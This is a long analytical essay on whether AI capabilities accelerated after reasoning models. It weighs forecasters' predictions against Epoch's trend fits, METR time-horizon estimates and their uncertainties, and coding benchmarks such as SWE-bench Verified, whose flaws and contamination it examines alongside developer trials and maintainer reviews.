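Ruthenis expected the weakness to show most in long projects, where a task gradually becomes more complicated than any pattern the model has memorised. He thought programming agents would break down in large codebases and game-playing agents would get stuck in loops. He also noted that METR's tasks are set in unusually clean environments, where less can go wrong than in real work.

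His predictions for the following years have a mixed record.

Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored about 13 points above GPT-4.5, which scored about 11 points above GPT-4, so the prediction failed by that measure. But he meant a model trained with about 100 times as much computation as GPT-4, and he correctly expected OpenAI to give the name GPT-5 to something else. He also predicted that "meaningless benchmark jumps" would continue, which makes it hard to prove him wrong with any index.

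He was too optimistic about AI on FrontierMath. He mostly expected models to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. But GPT-5.2 reached 40.3% that December.

His claim that models were still as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, has held up less well. It is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, even allowing for how clean the tasks were. That estimate also weakens his argument that the simple agent programs of early 2023 would have brought out any seed of real autonomy in language models. Those programs failed with the models of 2023, but that is little evidence of what better models can do.

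He also predicted that RLVR would not carry over much to work that is hard to check. At the end of 2025, Leech still considered this unclear.

Demski's point that researchers can try again after each failure matters most here. Developers can train models on each failure in a list as specific as Ruthenis's. Ruthenis would expect that training to add more tasks the models can do, without helping them with the tasks in between. Benson-Tilsen similarly objects that fixing weaknesses one by one produces systems that do more and more tasks but remain uncreative. Retrying works much better on many small defects that researchers can see than on one large defect that nobody knows how to describe.

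Ruthenis had expected the alternatives to his view to look much less likely by the end of 2025. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was more confident than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but he still gave about a 20% chance to scenarios in which they prove transformative or worse.

### Patel's dilemma about learning on the job

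Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies buy large numbers of training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People do not need to rehearse every program they might use, because they learn at work. Patel argues that if models will soon learn that way too, these environments are pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not near.

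Patel defines AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks those jobs require many skills that nobody can teach in advance. One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees that it could be done, but he thinks no one would find it worthwhile to train a model on the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then again for the next small task. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

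The second half of the dilemma is stronger. If most jobs depend on what people learn on the job, a model that cannot learn that way will not automate them, no matter how many programs it has practised on.

The simple answer to the first half is that companies need products now, and no model that learns on the job is yet for sale. Mowshowitz (2026) gives roughly this reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, arguing that reinforcement learning clearly works and learning on the fly does not. It is also more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but not for the habits and knowledge particular to each company.

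Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised a more fundamental objection when Patel asked him the question in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that the environments are not meant to teach every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts, mostly fiction, and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by a rough form of linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widens. He said that Anthropic already saw substantial carry-over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it cannot.

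If Amodei is right, a model becomes a general learner by practising many separate skills, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. But he runs a company that sells these models, and in the interview he gave no measurements of how much practice on some skills improves others. He also admitted a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel has since moved closer to this position. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls it an open empirical question whether RLVR generalises that far. He also argues that reinforcement learning is limited by its need for many attempts from the same starting point. He thinks this is one reason models have improved slowly at operating ordinary software through a screen, even though a program can easily check, for example, whether an order went through.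 A developer can make a thousand copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, but they cannot rerun an election or the founding of a company.

This is plausible, though Patel mentions other likely causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. He also expects progress on computer use to speed up once models can build the imitation websites themselves.

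The same essay describes a model at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week and then builds what it learned into its weights. RLVR is important in this scenario because it makes the model competent enough to be worth sending out to gain experience. This largely undermines the first half of the dilemma, because training in separate skills is not pointless if it makes learning on the job possible.

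### Whether AI research needs creative models

*AI 2027* argues that models could speed up AI research first and catch up elsewhere later, which challenges both Patel's and Benson-Tilsen's positions. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem of learning. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so he takes the fact that companies teach this as a sign that they don't expect to automate AI research soon. But companies may teach it only because their customers make slides.

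Demski's version of the idea requires less of the models, because people would still supply the creativity while models searched the literature, combined existing ideas and wrote the code. He thinks AI researchers have always had far more ideas than they could try. A professor's design for an artificial mind might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If models cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try many neglected ideas and find out much sooner which ones fail.

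Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would speed up the search for AGI but doubted it would more than double the pace, because the ideas he thinks are missing come from long struggle.

The disagreement is about whether the missing ideas already exist somewhere in the literature but haven't been implemented properly. If they do, people could find them quickly once programming takes little effort. Neither man had much evidence on this. During the exchange, Demski lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would outdo people at almost everything by 2030 from 50% or 60% to about 30%. He had concluded that this would require either one or two more changes in training as large as RLVR, or enough progress from scaling alone before the money ran short around 2028.

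### Results from 2026 onward that would count against each author

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably would not do within a few years of 2025: come up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own; do insightful science by themselves; and match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data, a figure he later thought should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. If models did any of these, it would count heavily against his view. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by February 2026 people were setting AI systems research-level questions in mathematics, but answering them does not show that a system can invent a concept that others go on to use.

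According to Leech, the strongest evidence against this case would be broad improvement on work that developers had not trained models for. He suggested testing whether RLVR helps with tasks that no program can check, and whether models improve as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. A convincing test would also have to rule out semantic duplicates of its questions in the training data, which outsiders can do only when a developer publishes that data.

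Ruthenis would be wrong if language models became autonomous engineers worth ten ordinary ones, or agents that could take on almost any kind of work, before a different approach to AI arrived. He also made an exception for mathematics, writing that if models solved it, his other predictions might no longer hold. That exception now matters because several AI systems got a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The same review found that models still could not turn a one-paragraph request into an excellent original game with ten hours of play, which is closer to the long projects Ruthenis expected them to fail at.

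Patel's dilemma would fail if a model trained only on a wide range of simulated tasks could join an unfamiliar company and become useful about as fast as a new employee. It would not matter much whether the model stored what it learned in its weights or in a very long context window. His forecast would also be too slow if models reached human-level learning on the job well before 2030. A product merely called "continual learning" would not contradict his forecast, since he predicted AI companies would probably release one in 2026.

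## Whether measured progress sped up

Scores in programming and mathematics almost certainly rose faster after reasoning models arrived than before. How much faster is harder to determine, partly because progress was unusually slow in the year after GPT-4, which makes later progress look fast by comparison.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran the most thorough test in its April 2026 study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* The study used four measures: Epoch's own index; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which follows a straight line when the doubling time is constant; a measure built from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME; and results from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs that classify data.

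Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The same gain every year |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest, each with its own level and slope |
| Line with an optional bend | Either one rate throughout, or a single change of rate at a date the computer picks |
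| Log-augmented line | Gains that grow, but very gradually |
| Quadratic | Yearly gains that rise by a fixed amount |
| Power law | Progress proportional to time raised to a power above 1 |
| Exponential | Yearly gains that rise by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | Gains that grow so fast that the curve becomes infinite at a particular date |

METR's measure is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. None of the eight curves levels off like the S-curves that Ge and colleagues fitted, so the study doesn't test their forecast directly.

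A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves on how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the index, it started with models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves, and measured each one's error in predicting scores over the next six months. Then it added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. Epoch had decided beforehand to use six months as its main test, because a shorter period hardly counts as forecasting and a longer one would have used up too much of the data.

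More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that used straight lines between successive record-holders to reduce the effect of the number of releases. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch therefore found both the one-time jump in level and the steeper slope that the rival readings predict. The steeper slope is a break in trend for as long as it lasts.

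This evidence has three limitations. On any single measure, some of the other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The three measures also overlap. FrontierMath counts towards both the index and the mathematics measure, and the index tracks METR's horizon closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be. Finally, Epoch already knew that reasoning models had arrived when it chose which curves to try, and testing on later data does not fully protect against this hindsight.

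The study also cannot show which part of the new approach mattered, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long written reasoning within a few months of each other. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a label for all three.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch suggests this may be because the test is unusually restrictive. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

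If the restrictions explain the result, it supports Leech's view that models improved mainly at what developers trained them for. But the shortage of early data alone could also explain it. With few data points, a straight line tends to predict better than more flexible curves, which start to fit the noise. WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence that the speed-up was narrow, but it is a reason to look for more tests outside the usual training targets.

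### Why the break date moves

Epoch has published two sets of growth rates for its index, and they appear to disagree about when progress changed.

Epoch AI produced the earlier set from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score to date when they were released. It fitted two straight lines that met at a break, with the date of the break chosen by computer to give the best fit. In the best fit, progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released.

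There was decent evidence that a line with one bend fit the data better than a straight line. The data favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and by 5.7 to 1 under a stricter one. The size and date of the change were much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 1.4-fold.

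Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using index scores as of 1 September 2026. Non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models improved by 14.

| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| First model in the fit | December 2021 | March 2023 |
| Earlier rate (points a year) | 8 | 6 |
| Later rate (points a year) | 15 | 14 |
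| When the change comes | April 2024, chosen by the computer | September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |

The earlier rates differ partly because the first analysis includes 2022, when scores rose quickly. The dates differ mainly because lines that have to meet cannot show a sudden jump. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Epoch's line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for other models is at about 132.6. That jump of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Joined lines can only reach the higher level if the faster rise starts before the jump. If the two separate lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. One might therefore expect this method to put the break in April 2024 even if the whole change happened in September.

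The break date also depends on the ability. *TasteVal*, which tests judgement about AI experiments, has one in December 2025, according to *TasteVal* (2026).

### A slow year after GPT-4

Another reason for an early break may be that non-reasoning models had already sped up, as Epoch's scores suggest. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. A year after that, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year in which they gained 11 points.

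That last figure is not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The slow year might have been the normal pace, in which case something sped up progress in early 2024, before reasoning models. Or GPT-4 might have been so far ahead that other companies needed a year to catch up. Measurement error could also explain some of the lull, since GPT-4's 90% interval on the index runs from about 121 to 130.

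The size of the one-time gain from reasoning models depends on how fast non-reasoning models would have kept improving. Reasoning models' scores rose roughly linearly up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which scored 162.5. If non-reasoning models had continued to gain 6 points a year after GPT-4.5, their best score by then would have been about 145 or 146, and reasoning models would have brought progress forward by nearly three years. At 11 points a year, their best score would have been about 152, and the lead would be roughly one year. Nesov's prediction that the gain would be worth less than a year looks clearly wrong if the rate was 6 points and only slightly low if it was 11.

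### METR's doubling times

METR's series goes back further, so it gives a better idea of the usual pace of progress before GPT-4. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 13 models, ending with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

They also checked for a recent change by looking only at 2023 to 2025 and leaving out the 66 shortest tasks, which each take a person less than a minute. Growth was within 11% of the long-run rate. They thought progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in that trend.

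More releases made the faster trend easier to see. By August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows METR's doubling times on both suites and the equivalent annual growth.

| Models included | Older suite | Newer suite |
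|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top row on the right combines old estimates for those models with new ones for the rest.

The doubling time falls as the starting date moves later, whereas constant growth would give about the same doubling time in every row. However, a trend measured from 2024 begins at the end of the slow year, so it includes the whole recovery but leaves out the slowdown before it. On the newer suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version OpenAI released eight months later had a horizon of 3.6 minutes.

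A rough way to avoid this is to compare models that were each well ahead when they came out. On the older suite, the horizon was about 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 (May 2020), 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It doubled every 198 days on average from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 171 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is only about 16% faster.

The newer suite makes the change look much bigger. It puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320, so the doubling time falls from about 225 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to about 151 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which makes growth about 50% faster. Both calculations use only three models and take GPT-3's estimate from the older suite. Still, they suggest a smaller acceleration than the 2024 trend does, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the tasks.

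METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to include more long tasks and fix faulty ones. It did not intend to change the trend, but the new mix lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but that had much less effect.

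Both the older and the newer suite show faster progress in 2024. It is less certain whether the new pace is much faster than that of 2019 to 2023.

### Telling seven months from four

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. After two years, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one.

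With perfect measurements, two releases would be enough to tell these rates apart. Real models scatter around the trend, because some are better than others for their date and METR cannot measure any of them exactly. Suppose that the typical scatter is half a doubling, so that about two-thirds of models fall within a factor of 1.4 of the trend. Suppose also that a new frontier model comes out every two months. The uncertainty in the measured growth rate is then:

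standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

Seven releases, two months apart, cover a year. Measured in years from the middle release, their squared distances add up to 0.78, and the square root is 0.88. The standard error is 0.5 ÷ 0.88, or 0.57 doublings a year. The usual margin of error is twice that, about 1.1 doublings a year.

If the true doubling time is four months, a typical set of results would look like this:

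| Releases | Months covered | Doublings a year | Doubling times still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 ± 2.7 | 2.1 to 38 months |
| 5 | 8 | 3 ± 1.9 | 2.4 to 11 months |
| 6 | 10 | 3 ± 1.4 | 2.7 to 7.7 months |
| 7 | 12 | 3 ± 1.1 | 2.9 to 6.4 months |
| 10 | 18 | 3 ± 0.7 | 3.3 to 5.1 months |

If the old rate of seven months is known exactly, ruling it out takes seven releases over a full year. If an analyst has to estimate the old rate from equally noisy data, the comparison needs about nine releases on each side of the break. With twice as much scatter, ruling out even an exactly known rate takes 11 releases over 20 months.

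This is why the March 2025 paper, published when the first reasoning model was only six months old, could reasonably report steady growth while later analyses of the same kind of data found a speed-up. For the same reason, a slowdown in late 2026 would probably not be clear from METR's data until well into 2027.

Ho and colleagues ran a simulation whose result looks much more optimistic. They created simulated models whose ability suddenly began to rise twice as fast, along with benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate. They then generated scores from these and checked whether their method could detect the acceleration from the scores alone. With a moderate amount of noise, it did so within two or three months.

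Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. Detection took about four times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline. Detection was also 27% faster when every developer's models accelerated than when only a quarter of models did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

But the method is quick partly because it flags accelerations so readily. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. If an acceleration is as likely as not beforehand and the method never misses a real one, a flag at the average false-positive rate raises the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

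On real scores, the method found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This was just short of the method's twofold threshold, so it didn't count as a detection. Any threshold is arbitrary, though, so missing it narrowly is little reason to doubt the speedup. The better evidence is that the faster rate continued after the break. A forecast that Ho and colleagues made from the data available in September 2024 was slightly too low for the following year, and all the later record-holders were reasoning models.

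### How far the horizon estimates can move

METR's estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only 31 tasks in the newer suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. Across the whole suite, according to Fithian, METR used estimated times for 29% of tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much errors in task-length estimates matter. About 80% of the estimates seem to be within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single timed attempt is often off by a factor of two or three, because people work at different speeds. With errors this large, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%,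 but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which extends it to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

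A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon just as much. About 15% of METR's task suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

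Errors of this size matter much less for a long trend than for a short one. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 138 days if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and every 153 days if it is a little over 7 hours. Measured only from GPT-5, six months before Opus 4.6, and with GPT-5's estimate unchanged, the doubling time is 104 days with the higher figure and 180 with the lower one, so the same handful of tasks could determine whether the trend shows a clear acceleration or none.

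ErnestScribbler found the long-run doubling time robust, with one possible exception. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people given the easier tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it did. Testing this requires data that METR has not published.

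METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build in exponential growth. Fithian does not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. The flat stretch in difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes can explain only part of the speed-up, because horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes.

The suite has too few tasks left at the top of its range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded version nearly saturated only weeks after its release. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a model can do most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. This is why METR limits reliable estimates to 16 hours. Its series could therefore show that models had become much better by May 2026, but no longer whether the doubling time was still getting shorter.

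METR's November 2026 update adds longer tasks, which should make the strongest models measurable again. It also adds more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. This changes the mix of tasks, and the previous change shortened the estimated post-2023 doubling time by a fifth. Comparisons between the old and new task sets will be safest for models that METR has run on both.

### Measures that show less

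The time horizon when models cannot write out their reasoning has grown much more slowly. It has doubled about once a year since 2019, a rate that implies about ninefold growth in the little over three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. METR's ordinary time horizon grew about 200-fold in the slightly shorter period between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The tasks are different, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. METR also lets models use tools, run code and correct their mistakes over many steps. But the gap is so large that a good part of the recent progress probably came from models learning to use a long working process rather than from doing much more in a single step. That fits Epoch's finding that the speed-up came with reasoning models. If so, the future of the trend depends on how much further developers can extend that process. A single growth rate for the whole period could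 still hide a modest acceleration within it.

ADeLe rates many abilities separately, starting from a large collection of existing test questions. Each question has ratings for how much it requires of various kinds of thinking and knowledge, all made with the same written rubrics (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). A physics question might need a lot of scientific knowledge but very little social understanding.

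The next step is to run a model on the questions and group them by their rating on one scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, and 16,108 questions. The scale for knowledge of natural science goes from 0 to 5. The model's success rate falls as the rating rises, and a fitted logistic curve crosses 50% at 4.3, so the model's ability on that scale is 4.3. The method assumes that the questions' other demands are too low to make the model fail.

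This could help settle whether the acceleration was broad. A 14-point rise on Epoch's index might come from every ability improving or from a few improving a great deal, and the index alone does not show which. The ADeLe results that Leech cites do not show a slowdown.

There is too little data so far to establish a rate of progress for any one ability. By the calculation above, even a large change in speed takes seven or more releases to confirm, and Leech's comparison of OpenAI's models covers only a few. Scores on some of the scales may also be nearing the maximum. If a 2024 model already reached 4.3 out of 5 on natural science, few questions remain for measuring whether later models improved faster.

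## Gains in coding

In 2023 language models could write short programs on request, and by 2026 they could repair large ones. That looks like a new ability, but it could also be an old one with far fewer mistakes. A growth rate alone doesn't show which it is.

### From short functions to large projects

GPT-4 solved about three-quarters of Leetcode's easy problems, which ask for a short piece of code and state exactly what it should do. A professional programmer more often starts with a bug report for a large program and has to find the fault before fixing it. In October 2023, *SWE-bench* introduced a test of that work, with 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

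Each problem starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches edits that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

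Models could have gone from solving 2% of these problems to solving nearly all of them just by making fewer mistakes at each step, without gaining any new ability. Fewer mistakes could also lengthen a model's time horizon. If a fix takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 68% of the time solves 2% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time solves 97%. If this explanation is right, the models of 2023 already had the skills they needed but used them too unreliably.

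Real work differs from this because a programmer can notice a mistake and try again. A coding agent gives a model the same chance. It is a program that lets the model open files, run code and read the error messages before deciding what to do next. The ability to find and fix their own mistakes is the best candidate for something new in these models, and RLVR probably strengthened it, since DeepSeek's model began checking its own work during that training.

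### Why percentages hide growth near the ceiling

Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Kaliaperumal (2026) collected scores on this version in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. The last column gives the odds of solving a problem (the share solved divided by the share failed).

| Date | Model | Score | Odds |
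|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 1.0 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 2.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 19 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 32 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so models had gone from solving almost no issues to solving about half of a somewhat fairer set before reasoning models had much effect. Anthropic may already have used reinforcement learning on code, which doesn't require training a model to reason at length.

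Under the formula behind Epoch's index, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor but add fewer points near the top of a test. Kaliaperumal estimated that the odds on SWE-bench Verified grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model family that starts at 50% reaches 85% after one year, 97% after two and 99.5% after three. The yearly gain falls from 35 points to 12 and then to about 2, even though the odds keep growing at the same rate.

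The actual growth was much more uneven than that estimate implies. The odds rose 1.9-fold in the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026, then 5.7-fold in the next three. The fit uses only 14 scores, some from the developers and some from independent testers, who run the models with different software. This can change a score by several points. For example, Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 80.9%, about four points above the one in the table.

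Odds also exaggerate small differences between high scores. The two-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 is ten problems out of 500, but it raises the odds from 19 to 32. If a few of those problems are faulty, the comparison means very little.

### Why OpenAI dropped the test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

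Some tests checked for details missing from the task description. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues that the original programmer fixed at once, but the model sees the description of only one.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework involved. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the test. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

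These faults cast doubt on the July 2026 scores. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only about 15 problems, so it must have passed at least about 67 of the faulty ones. A model might guess some hidden requirements from a project's conventions, as an experienced contributor could. The audit may also have been too strict, since Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. But even by that estimate, 97% would be suspiciously high. Epoch now labels the test "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

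Familiarity with the projects probably helped at lower scores too. According to the counts in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), more than half of the problems in the original SWE-bench come from Django and the algebra library SymPy. Both are public and widely discussed, so any training data drawn from the web includes a lot of text about them. The rise from 2% to around 75% is still too large to attribute mainly to faulty tests, but the rise from 85% to 97% is weak evidence of anything.

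OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a 13-fold rise in the odds. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the faults make the test too easy by letting incomplete fixes pass, so the scores could be either too high or too low.

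### Developers who were slower with AI

Solving test problems doesn't show that a model saves people time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI tools save time for experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

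The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves. The two results are compatible because these developers were fast without help and had to explain tasks to the model, wait for it and check its work. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time. But the trial is a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

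METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with about 40 developers. In early 2026 it reported that, in contrast to the earlier trial, newer models probably sped developers up considerably. But it no longer trusted the method, because some developers had refused to take part or held back certain tasks to avoid working without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five AI-friendly tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 14%. Many developers were also running several agents at once by then, so time per task no longer reflected their daily output.

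The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is some of the best evidence that the 2025 gains were useful outside benchmarks. METR could not say how large the speed-up was, so the trials can't show whether usefulness grew as fast as test scores.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Part of the gap between scores and usefulness comes from work that tests do not check. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes that AI models wrote for SWE-bench problems. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

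Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

Some rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Models also improved in ways that test scores hardly show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of the 95 issues, only three more than Claude Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 passed 61 and wrote considerably worse code than either.

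Maintainer approval and test scores clearly differ in level, but a break in trend depends on how their growth differs, which is much less certain. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). That difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best of their time. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test scores.

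METR does not treat the rejections as proof of a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

A later benchmark tests whether maintainers would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the requirements a change must meet for them to accept it. A model that misses any of these requirements gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria that includes less important ones such as readability.

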